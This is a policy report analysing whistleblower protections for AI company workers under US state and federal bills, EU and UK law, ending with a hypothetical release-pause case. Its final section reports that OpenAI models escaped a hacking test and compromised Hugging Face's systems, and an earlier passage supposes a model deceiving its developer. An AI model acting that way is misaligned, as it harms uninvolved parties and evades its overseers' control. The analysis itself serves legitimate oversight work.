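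In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed adding worker protections to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment, SA 6115, as nearly identical to S. 1792. They count its coverage of contractors and its remedies as improvements, although S. 1792 already covers independent contractors and offers double back pay. The amendment's main advantage is that it gives the protections a better chance of a vote.

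The same month, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a much broader proposal with rules on transparency, outside audits, cybersecurity and job training. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft takes several provisions, including whistleblower protections, from earlier bipartisan bills. But the draft's whistleblower section leaves out the danger clause that was in the bill Obernolte had sponsored a year before, and would protect employees and independent contractors only for reporting violations of federal law.

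Bullock thinks this would add little, because state laws, including California's, already protect reports of violations. That is true for most staff at leading AI companies, though workers in states with weak laws would gain some protection. He reports that Trahan's office was open to adding protection for danger reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also notes that, unlike the California and Illinois laws, the draft does not require developers to tell workers about their rights or give them an anonymous internal channel.

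The draft uses SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define catastrophic risk, but it does not require the harm to come from a single incident. A model that would help ten separate attackers kill 40 people each could therefore count as a catastrophic risk. This broader definition would affect what companies must assess and publish, but it would not directly help an employee who warned of the attacks, because the whistleblower section does not protect reports of catastrophic risk. The employee would need to show that the company had broken a federal rule, for example by leaving the attacks out of a required risk assessment.

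On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the frontier AI part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill restores the single-incident rule. Unlike SB 53, it also counts help with a "cyber weapon" as a kind of catastrophic conduct, even if a human directs the attack. The summary lists no whistleblower section.

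The FRONTIER Act could still help whistleblowers indirectly by making it illegal to conceal some dangers. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally, to a new official in the Commerce Department. A company that concealed such a risk would break federal law, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee in California who reported the concealment.

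The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop developing, deploying or using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. The bill would not, however, protect employees who tell the government that such an order is needed. Licensed outside auditors would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the very largest developers would have to retain an auditor for continuing assessments.

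### What would remain of the state laws

Both House proposals would preempt, or override, some state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the draft would spare generally applicable state laws, common-law remedies and rules on how companies deploy and use AI.

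New York's section 740, the Illinois Whistleblower Act and California's section 1102.5 should survive, because they apply to every industry. Lawsuits for wrongful termination in violation of public policy should survive too. Workers in New York and Illinois would keep their protection for reporting substantial and specific dangers.

In California, protection for danger reports depends on SB 53's ban on retaliation, section 1107.1, which applies only to frontier developers and so is not a general law. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, and to strike it down if a company can comply only by changing how it develops models. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), when it held that California could not regulate slaughterhouses indirectly by banning the sale of certain meat.

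Under that test, section 1107.1 has a good chance of surviving. A company can comply while training and releasing any models it likes, as long as it does not punish people who warn about them. Its lawyers would argue that the draft defines development to include deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and that the section interferes with how a company makes that decision. The employee's argument seems better, but an employee would have to make a career decision before any court had ruled on the question.

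SB 53's rules on frameworks and public statements are much more exposed to preemption. If Congress overrides them, employees can no longer report breaches as violations of California law. Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a coalition letter that opposed exchanging state AI laws for federal whistleblower protection because the conduct workers reported "would no longer be violations of a law". This objection is strongest against a law that preempts state rules without replacing them. Under the draft, federal transparency rules would replace many of the state ones, and section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations, so employees would lose protection only to the extent that the federal duties were weaker.

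The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower. Trahan's office describes it as covering state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, but does not list protection from retaliation among the subjects covered. Section 1107.1 would therefore be safer under this bill than under the draft. An express exception for state whistleblower laws would remove the remaining doubt.

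### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The defense bill had made the most progress. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). SA 6115, however, was a proposed amendment and not yet part of the bill. For it to become law, the Senate would have to adopt it or negotiators would have to put its protections in the final text, and both chambers would then have to pass that text.

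The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

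| Proposal | What workers could report | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792 and H.R. 3460) | Security lapses, federal violations, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | No preemption clause | Introduced in May 2025 and sent to committees in both chambers |
| SA 6115 | Nearly the same as S. 1792 | Not part of the proposal as Sayidali and colleagues describe it | Proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the defense bill, which is not yet law |
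| Great American AI Act | Federal violations | Would override laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, with its frontier AI rules now in a separate bill |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No whistleblower section in the sponsors' summary | Would override rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Introduced in July 2026 and sent to two House committees |

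## Where a report may go and what retaliation costs

An employee with a well-founded warning about a catastrophic risk can lose protection by giving it to the wrong person. SB 53 protects danger reports only if they go to a short list of recipients, which doesn't include the press or the public. European and British law can allow a worker to go public if the danger is grave enough. A California company that retaliates faces a lawsuit and perhaps an injunction, but the civil penalty is at most $10,000 per violation.

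### The permitted recipients

Under section 1107.1, a covered employee may take a warning to any of these:

- The Attorney General, including through the office's whistleblower hotline.
- A federal authority.
- A person with authority over the employee, such as a manager.
- Another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The employee may choose among them and does not have to try the company first.

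The Act does not define "federal authority". The FBI would surely count, and so would the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. LawAI and Luskin both think the phrase may not include members of Congress, and Luskin points out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act names members and committees of Congress expressly. An employee who wants to brief a senator would be safer telling the Attorney General or a federal agency as well. Luskin is also unsure whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's, but this hardly matters, because the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway.

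Talking to colleagues is a less obvious risk. An evaluator who is unsure about an alarming test result might ask a teammate to look at it. Section 1107.1 does not protect that conversation if the teammate has no authority to investigate or fix the problem. Posting the result in a company-wide chat channel would reach managers, who are permitted recipients, but also hundreds of people who are not. The company could then say that it fired the evaluator for telling those other people.

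Journalists, outside researchers and foreign regulators are not permitted recipients either. LawAI notes that the Act does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in extreme cases of imminent danger. The Right to Warn letter asked companies to tolerate public disclosure once other processes had failed, but SB 53 does not require them to.

### Why the emergency office is not on the list

Section 1107.1 does not protect reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, even though the office collects reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Section 1102.5 protects reports to any government agency, but only if they disclose a violation. An employee is therefore protected when telling the office that the company concealed an incident, but has no clear protection for warning it that a lawful release is about to cause one.

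LawAI calls this separation unusual, and the Act gives no reason for it. The California Legislature seems to have divided reports by type, with incidents going to the emergency office and employees' warnings to the Attorney General, whose staff are used to investigating companies.

Even a careful employee could be left unprotected, depending on which office they contact. Suppose a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, and the company reports this to the emergency office on time but leaves out how often it happened. If the omission makes the report materially misleading, the company has broken the law, and an employee who corrects the record is protected. If the report is incomplete but not materially misleading, there may be no violation, and an employee who gives the office the missing details may have no protection. Giving the same details to the Attorney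 General would be protected if the danger met SB 53's tests.

A warning can still reach the emergency office indirectly, because the Attorney General may pass employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Before doing so, the Attorney General must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include the risk that someone will identify the employee.

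As LawAI notes, a developer that discovers a specific and substantial danger does not itself have to report it to the emergency office. Large developers need only send the office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Ganz and Koch conclude that the burden of reporting concrete risks from released models falls entirely on whistleblowers. They hope the office will shift some of that burden to companies by specifying in detail what they must assess. The Act may not give the office that power, since it expressly requires the office only to set up a way for companies to submit their summaries.

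### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action the company has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. LawAI considers the quarterly duty the most important feature because it lets the board see what employees are worried about and check on the people who run the process.

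This timetable is too slow for a dispute about a release. If an evaluator reports on Monday that a model due out on Friday has no working safeguard, the Act allows the company to wait four weeks before sending its first update and until the end of the quarter before telling the directors. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has pointed to the European Union's deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond. Those deadlines would give employees more certainty, but both would still fall after the Friday release.

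The Act does not define "reasonable". LawAI worries that a company could put the reporting channel under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive whom a whistleblower might accuse.

Anonymity is weak because few people can use the channel, and fewer still know what a given report describes. Suppose 60 of a company's 3,000 employees are covered employees, and eight of those 60 have seen a particular test result. A report that describes the result narrows the search to eight people before the company checks login records or writing style. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify the author, and the Act does not explicitly forbid them from trying. Sharing test results more widely inside the company would protect anonymity more than opening the channel to all 3,000 employees, which would not help if only eight people knew the result.

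Reporting to the government doesn't remove this problem. LawAI notes that SB 53 sets no anonymity or confidentiality requirements for reports to the Attorney General, although it exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law. Even if the office keeps the name secret, the company will notice when investigators arrive, and it may be able to guess who made the report if only a few people had the relevant information.

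In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) examine how an auditor could choose partly at random which company to audit, so that the company cannot be sure a report prompted the audit. They measure this protection by δ, the most that adding or removing one report may change the probability of any given pattern of audits. If δ is 0.1, a company that starts with even odds on whether someone filed a report can guess correctly at most 55% of the time after seeing the audits.

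The simplest method is to ignore the reports some of the time and pick a company at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this is barely better than always picking at random. With five companies, a random choice finds the one with the most reports 20% of the time, and at a δ of 0.1 the simplest method cannot exceed 30%. They propose a better method that adds random noise to a running count of reports, but it becomes reliable only when one company has many more reports than the others.

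Neither method suits a single urgent warning. If one report can raise the chance of an audit by at most 10 percentage points, an evaluator who is the only person reporting a dangerous release will probably not trigger an audit. An office that believed the warning would have to investigate at once and accept that the company might work out who sent it. So in the most urgent cases, employees have to rely more on the ban on retaliation than on anonymity.

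### When a grave danger allows a worker to go public

When a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects the employee who reports it only if the danger is severe enough. The European Union and the United Kingdom also protect reports of less serious problems, but the severity of the problem determines how widely a worker may speak about it.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, either inside their organization or to a public authority. It sets no minimum harm. Under Article 15, a worker may also disclose a breach publicly in any of these situations:

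- The worker has reported it to an authority, and no appropriate action followed in time, which normally means within three months.
- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that it may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- The worker has reasonable grounds to fear that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

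The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 goes further because it covers dangers as well as violations. A worker can report a likely danger to the health or safety of "any individual", so one potential victim is enough. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Telling the employer requires little more than that, while telling an official regulator also requires a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true. To tell a journalist, the worker must normally meet further conditions, such as having already raised the matter or reasonably fearing a cover-up. Section 43H drops those conditions if the problem is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The worker must still reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, must not be seeking personal gain, and must have chosen the recipient reasonably.

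A safety researcher in London who believes that a planned release would probably lead to an attack killing 40 people can warn a manager without estimating the death toll. If the manager ignores the warning and the release is a day away, the researcher can go to a newspaper and argue that the danger is exceptionally serious, and a tribunal would very likely agree. If it did not, the researcher would lose protection for talking to the newspaper but not for warning the manager. In California, a warning that the release would kill 40 people and injure nobody else would fall below SB 53's severity threshold, whoever received it.

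Under the British law, the tribunal decides for itself whether the problem was exceptionally serious, so a worker who makes a reasonable mistake can lose. The EU's test is easier to meet because it requires only reasonable grounds. British workers may also have difficulty when the probability of harm is low. In *Kraus v Penson*, a case about a breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. An employer could argue that a one-in-ten chance of an attack fails that test. The worker's best reply is that the law requires only that people are likely to be endangered, and that a one-in-ten chance of being killed is already a danger.

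Giving people more freedom to publish as the danger grows also creates a problem, because the gravest AI dangers are often those whose details would do the most damage in public, such as a reliable way around the safeguards against weapons requests. Section 43H partly deals with this by requiring the choice of recipient to be reasonable. Telling a reporter that a safeguard fails would be much easier to defend than posting the method online.

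New York's section 740 works similarly but does not cover reports to the press. A worker must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, but not if there is an "imminent and serious danger" to public health or safety.

| Law | Minimum for protection | What a graver danger allows |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for dangers that break no law | Risk of harm to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Nothing more |
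| New York's section 740 | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation | Going to a public body without notifying the employer |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | A breach of EU law in a listed field | Going public without reporting first |
| UK Employment Rights Act | A likely danger to any individual, or another listed problem such as a crime | Going public without meeting the usual conditions |

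California could add a similar rule without changing its severity threshold. For example, it could protect public disclosure of a catastrophic risk when harm is imminent and the Attorney General has failed to act. That would help employees whose warnings already qualify, but not those who warn of smaller dangers.

### The EU AI Act and its reporting tool

Article 87 of the EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the Directive's protections to people who report infringements of the Act, as Richter and Kusner note. Article 87 has applied since August 2, 2026. The Directive covers contractors and former staff as well as current employees. It takes effect through each member state's own law, so a worker who suffers retaliation would sue in a national court.

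A worker still needs a breach to report, but a breach is easier to find under the AI Act than under California law. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include serious dangers to public health and safety. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties. If a company releases a model that gives expert help with a weapon and has done nothing to reduce that risk, an employee can report the failure to mitigate. The Directive also covers potential breaches and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. The EU therefore leaves a much smaller gap in protection for workers who report dangers that break no law.

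The European AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language and any format. The tool encrypts what they send, and the office can reply with updates and further questions without learning who they are.

Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the AI Office if no American office has the expertise to handle them. An insider who did so would take a considerable risk. The AI Office is not a federal authority, so section 1107.1 would not protect the report, and someone employed in San Francisco under a California contract would normally have no claim in a European court. The insider's main protection would be anonymity.

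### Remedies and penalties

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches of SB 53's publishing and reporting rules, but the National Law Review notes that a covered employee can sue directly over retaliation. The burden of proof shifts to the company, which must show that it would have acted the same way without the report. If the employee wins, a court may order the company to pay the employee's lawyers' fees.

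SB 53 does not list the damages available. Luskin criticizes it for not specifying back pay, restored benefits, or compensatory and punitive damages, and expects the omission to cause more litigation. LawAI believes the employee would be entitled to damages under the existing Labor Code. LawAI's reading seems more likely to prevail, because SB 53 makes its remedies cumulative with those in all other state laws, but an employee may have to pay a lawyer to establish this.

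SB 53's most useful remedy is probably the injunction. A judge can order the company to undo the retaliation before the case ends, for instance by rehiring the employee. Someone seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to show that they are likely to win and that money could not make up for the harm, which is difficult when the harm is lost wages. Under SB 53, the employee need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must also consider whether other covered employees would be afraid to speak up, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct, and the injunction does not stop it from releasing the model.

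As LawAI points out, the $10,000 civil penalty for retaliation is tiny for a large frontier developer. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, it is 0.002% of annual revenue. Other violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million. A company that lied about its safety tests and then fired the employee who exposed the lie could therefore face a penalty 100 times as large for the lie as for the firing.

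A lawsuit would cost more. The AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that employees at these companies often earn mid-to-high six figures. An evaluator on $600,000 who was out of work for 18 months would lose $900,000 in pay. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act now before Congress, the company would owe double that, or $1.8 million, plus interest. The $1.8 million is only 0.36% of $500 million. Neither amount is likely to deter a company that thinks silencing a warning will save a valuable release.

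A company may worry more about bad publicity and having to hand over internal documents in court. But Luskin notes that SB 53 permits agreements to arbitrate disputes, and that the federal bill would void such agreements. Arbitration is usually private and sets no precedent. If most cases go to arbitration, courts will have few chances to explain what a "material" risk or a "single incident" is, and employees will remain uncertain about what those terms mean.

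### What the receiving offices have done

A protected report is of limited use if the office that receives it cannot act. The Attorney General's mandate over dangers that break no law is unclear. LawAI also notes that the emergency office has no clear power to make companies change their behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee could therefore warn every government recipient on SB 53's list and keep their job, and the release could still go ahead.

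New York has done the most to invite reports. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. According to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the alert named no company or investigation. It cited the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, as well as a state data-security law and the office's powers over privacy violations, hacking and fraud. The office invited reports of unsafe practices, but it can use these powers only when a law has been violated. Section 740 would protect a worker who reported a danger that broke no law, though the office might be able to do little about it.

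On November 17, James announced a unit for AI safety and enforcement, called ASSET, led by Cristy Phillips. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for investigations across the office. The unit also covers digital scams, privacy and online safety, so it will have to divide its time between these and frontier AI. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) says that a separate office, in the Department of Financial Services, is registering large developers and will oversee incident reporting. New York has split the work much as California has, but section 740 protects reports of danger to public bodies generally, so a worker who reports to the wrong office loses less than one in California would.

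California has concentrated on OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed the company in September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office's announcement of the suit, alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Employees are often the best source of evidence about what a company knew, so a case like this could make their reports more valuable to the state.

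Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Senator Wiener called this a mistake. The Attorney General's willingness to sue shows that the state can still act under other powers when an incident falls outside SB 53. But an employee who had warned of the hack in advance could not have counted on that, because protection depends on what the employee could reasonably believe at the time.

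California's AI expertise is growing slowly. Ganz and Koch reported in 2025 that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert, and they expected SB 53 to force the state to build knowledge it barely had. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up work on a system for independently auditing AI models, StateScoop reports. That system could eventually give the Attorney General somewhere to send technical warnings for checking. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still listed how to sort information about AI incidents among the choices California had to make. One of the report's contributors has since joined the emergency office.

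Official figures on how many employees have used the law are not due until January 1, 2027, when the Attorney General and the emergency office must begin publishing annual reports. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's listing for the emergency office's report, lists no earlier report. The Attorney General's report will cover only warnings from covered employees that the office has reviewed, so it will omit those sent to managers or federal agencies. It must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. If only two or three people have come forward, the Attorney General may be unable to say much about what they reported without helping their employers identify them.

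## One pause decision tested under each law

Suppose a large frontier developer in California has published a framework with a pause threshold. Under it, the company will not release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until safeguards against such help are in place. Tests show that a new model gives this help. The safeguards aren't ready, but on Monday the executives decide to release the model in ten days. The company estimates a one-in-20 chance that someone will use the model in a successful attack within a year, probably killing several hundred people.

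Four people who have read the test results object:

- The evaluator who ran the test.
- A security engineer who guards the model's weights.
- A training engineer who makes training runs faster and has no safety duties.
- A red-teamer whom the company pays directly, as an individual contractor, to attack its models.

On Tuesday each of them tells a manager that the release should wait. On Wednesday each writes to the state's Attorney General. On Friday the company fires the three employees and ends the red-teamer's contract because of what they said.

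The table treats the two federal proposals as if Congress had passed them. Each answer applies to both the internal objection and the letter, because on these facts each law protects both or neither.

| | SB 53, section 1107.1 | California's section 1102.5 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft | Illinois, from January 2027 | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
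| Security engineer | Uncertain | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Training engineer | No | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor | Only if legally an employee | Only if legally an employee | Yes | Probably | Only if legally an employee | Yes |

### The doubtful answers in California

The evaluator has the strongest case under section 1107.1. The company's own test showed that the model gives expert-level help, and under its framework, such help is a reason to wait. Those facts weaken any argument the company could make that a one-in-20 chance is not material or that the model only repeats published science. The company might also argue that the evaluator disclosed nothing on Tuesday because the executives already knew the result. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about section 1102.5 in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), holding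 that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation. A court would probably read "disclosing" in section 1107.1 the same way.

Whether the security engineer is a covered employee depends on how broadly a court reads responsibility for critical safety incidents. One argument for the broad reading is that the legislature treated the security of model weights as part of managing catastrophic risk, since a framework must describe how the company protects them. If the engineer is covered, the warning can be about biological weapons even though the engineer's job is to prevent theft, because section 1107.1, in FindLaw's copy, doesn't require the warning to relate to the employee's own duties.

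The training engineer has to rely on section 1102.5, and it is unclear whether a planned release already counts as a violation under that section. If the framework's clause forbids executives to approve a release before the safeguards are ready, they violated it on Monday. If it forbids only the release itself, the engineer must argue that a decision to break the law in ten days is close enough to a violation to be covered. The evaluator and the security engineer face the same doubt, but section 1107.1 may also protect them. All three would be safer under section 1102.5 if they waited until the eleventh day, when their warning could no longer prevent the release.

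California law protects the red-teamer only if a court treats them as an employee despite the contract, which is harder to argue for someone with many clients and their own business. A red-teamer who won that argument would probably be better protected than the training engineer, because red-teaming consists of assessing the relevant risks.

### What the federal proposals would add

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the danger-based bill in Congress, would protect all four. Its awkward requirement that the company has failed to respond appropriately to the danger should be easy to meet here, because the executives had seen the result and chose to release the model without the safeguards their own framework required. The letters should also qualify, because the bill protects reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" and does not say that the agency must be federal.

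Suppose the training engineer sends no letter but helps the evaluator write one. The bill protects people who assist an official investigation, but it does not expressly protect someone who helps a colleague make a report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would add that protection.

The Great American AI Act draft would protect someone warning of a biological weapon fairly well in this case, even though it covers only reports of federal violations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft requires large developers to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them, so breaking the pause clause would violate federal law. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on the full draft crossposted from the Canary Institute's blog, notes that the draft protects reports to a supervisor and covers contractors. The table says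 "probably" because the same doubt about timing remains.

The red-teamer would gain the most from this, because the three employees can already use section 1102.5. The draft would also give the letters more effect, because federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction against a developer that breaks its framework. SB 53 itself provides only for civil penalties.

The evaluator might lose state protection in exchange. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53 among the state laws that the draft would "federalize" and whistleblower protection among the standards that would move to the federal level. A company could cite this to argue that Congress meant to override section 1107.1, although a sponsor's explanation is weak evidence of what a statute means.

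### The same decision in Illinois and New York

If the company and its staff were in Illinois in 2027, the release would not by itself break SB 315, because its duty to follow a framework does not begin until 2028. The evaluator could still report the danger under SB 315. All three employees could use the older Illinois Whistleblower Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited* lets them report to a government agency, any supervisor, a principal officer or a board member. It also protects an employee who only threatens to report, so the company could not lawfully fire the evaluator on Tuesday to stop Wednesday's letter.

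SB 315 adds a sentence to that Act protecting employees who in good faith disclose "any violation" of SB 315. Unlike the Act's main clauses, the sentence doesn't name a recipient. From 2028, an employee who told a newspaper that the company had broken its framework could argue that the sentence protects them, though a court might limit the protection to disclosures made to the recipients named elsewhere in the Act.

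The red-teamer's position in Illinois could depend on where they work. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act* explains that the Act excludes independent contractors, using a strict test. In the Illinois General Assembly's definition, a worker is an employee unless all of these conditions hold:

- The worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
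- The work is outside the company's usual business, or the worker does it away from all the company's premises.
- The worker has an independently established trade or business.

A red-teamer who comes into the company's office to attack its models fails the condition about business and premises, so the Act treats them as an employee. A red-teamer who does the same work from home satisfies it, and the Act excludes them if the other two conditions also hold. This is an odd result, since where someone works doesn't affect what they know about a danger to the public. If the red-teamer instead worked for a separate testing firm and warned a supervisor at the developer, the Act could stop the testing firm from firing them, provided the supervisor made the firm aware of the warning.

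In New York, section 740 protects all four. The section, as reproduced by FindLaw, applies "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties", so it doesn't matter that the training engineer has no safety duties. Justia's *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition* (2022) defines employees to include individual contractors who further the company's business and are not employers themselves, so a red-teamer who had hired an assistant could lose protection. All four had also told the employer first, as New York normally requires.

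### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows how four changes to the original case would affect the evaluator, who starts with the best position in California.

| Change | SB 53, section 1107.1 | California's section 1102.5 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft | Illinois, from January 2027 | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company deletes the pause clause the day before | Protected for the danger only | Lost | Unchanged | Lost, unless federal rules require such a clause | Unchanged | Unchanged |
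| Test result is ambiguous | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Unchanged if the belief is honest | Weaker |
| Likely harm is 30 deaths | Protected for the violation only | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, under the older Act | Unchanged |
| Training continues with no release | Weaker | Lost | Weaker | Lost | Slightly weaker | Weaker |

Suppose the company removes the pause clause on Sunday, tells its staff, and follows SB 53's rules for publishing and justifying the change. On Monday it decides to go ahead with the release. The release now breaks no promise, so section 1102.5 no longer applies. The evaluator can still report the danger, but the training engineer has no statutory protection in California, and the security engineer's protection depends entirely on the broad reading of "covered employee".

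The draft federal law would fail for the same reason, unless the Commerce Department used its power to set a "minimum quality" for frameworks, which Bullock notes, to require pause clauses. Deleting one would then itself be a violation. The deletion hardly affects the danger-based laws. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it may even help the four, because removing a safety rule the day before breaking it is hard to describe as an appropriate response to a danger.

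**An ambiguous result.** Suppose five outside biologists review the model's answers. Three judge the help expert-level, two think it no better than a textbook, and the executives side with the minority. No law automatically withdraws protection. The evaluator agrees with the majority, so a court should find the evaluator's belief reasonable under section 1107.1, the federal bill and New York's section 740.

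Section 1102.5 and the draft protect the employees less here, particularly if the framework lets the executives decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The employees would have a stronger case if the framework required the company to wait whenever any reviewer found that the model gave expert-level help. The older Illinois Act requires only an honest belief, so it would best protect an employee who overestimated an uncertain result.

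Suppose the weapon is a toxin that doesn't spread between people, and testers expect 30 deaths and at most ten serious injuries. The total of at most 40 casualties is below SB 53's severity threshold. Section 1107.1 no longer protects the evaluator for warning of the danger, but it does protect the evaluator for reporting that the company is breaking its framework. The company might reply that a framework under SB 53 manages only catastrophic risks, so the pause clause cannot bind it when the danger is smaller. That argument is weak if the clause covers all expert-level help with biological weapons and mentions no number of victims.

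In Illinois in 2027, no framework duty would be in force yet, so only the older Whistleblower Act could protect someone who warned about 30 deaths. That Act, section 740 and the federal bill set no minimum level of harm, so they would protect the same people as before.

If the company keeps the model private and continues training it, a clause about release doesn't apply. Section 1102.5 and the draft offer no protection unless the framework restricts development or internal use. Section 1107.1 still applies, but the evaluator can no longer say that strangers will have the model in ten days. The evaluator must explain in the warning how someone could get expert help from a private model, for instance by stealing the weights or misusing employee access.

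In this version the security engineer may have the most valuable evidence. If the model's weights are poorly guarded, the engineer could report an "AI security vulnerability" under the federal bill without showing that the company had failed to respond. The case would be stronger if the engineer and the evaluator reported together, because the evaluator knows what the model can do and the engineer knows how easily someone could steal it.

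No single change leaves the evaluator without protection in California, because section 1107.1 covers both dangers and violations, but two changes together can. If the company deletes its clause and the likely harm is 30 deaths, neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 protects the evaluator, although the model and the missing safeguards are as dangerous as before. An evaluator in New York or Illinois could give the same warning and keep their protection.

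### A warning before the Hugging Face incident

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on July 11, 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, and that OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. The paper describes the attack as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models independently compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the models included the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, and acted in ways OpenAI had not anticipated.

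Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI's San Francisco office had told a manager and the Attorney General in early July that the test environment might fail to contain a model, and that the model could break into another company's systems.

**SB 53.** The evaluator would be a covered employee, but the publicly known harm was far below the severity threshold, so an evaluator who predicted exactly what happened would probably not have been protected for reporting the danger. A broader, less accurate warning that the model might reach a hospital or a power grid could have been protected, if the evaluator had evidence for it.

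The evaluator could have argued that an attack on Hugging Face alone might do enormous damage. Covino and colleagues call it the leading repository for AI models, tools and datasets, so an attacker who tampered with its files might harm many companies that download them. But the evaluator would have needed reasons to expect more than $1 billion in damage from this test and would also have had to show a danger to public health or safety.

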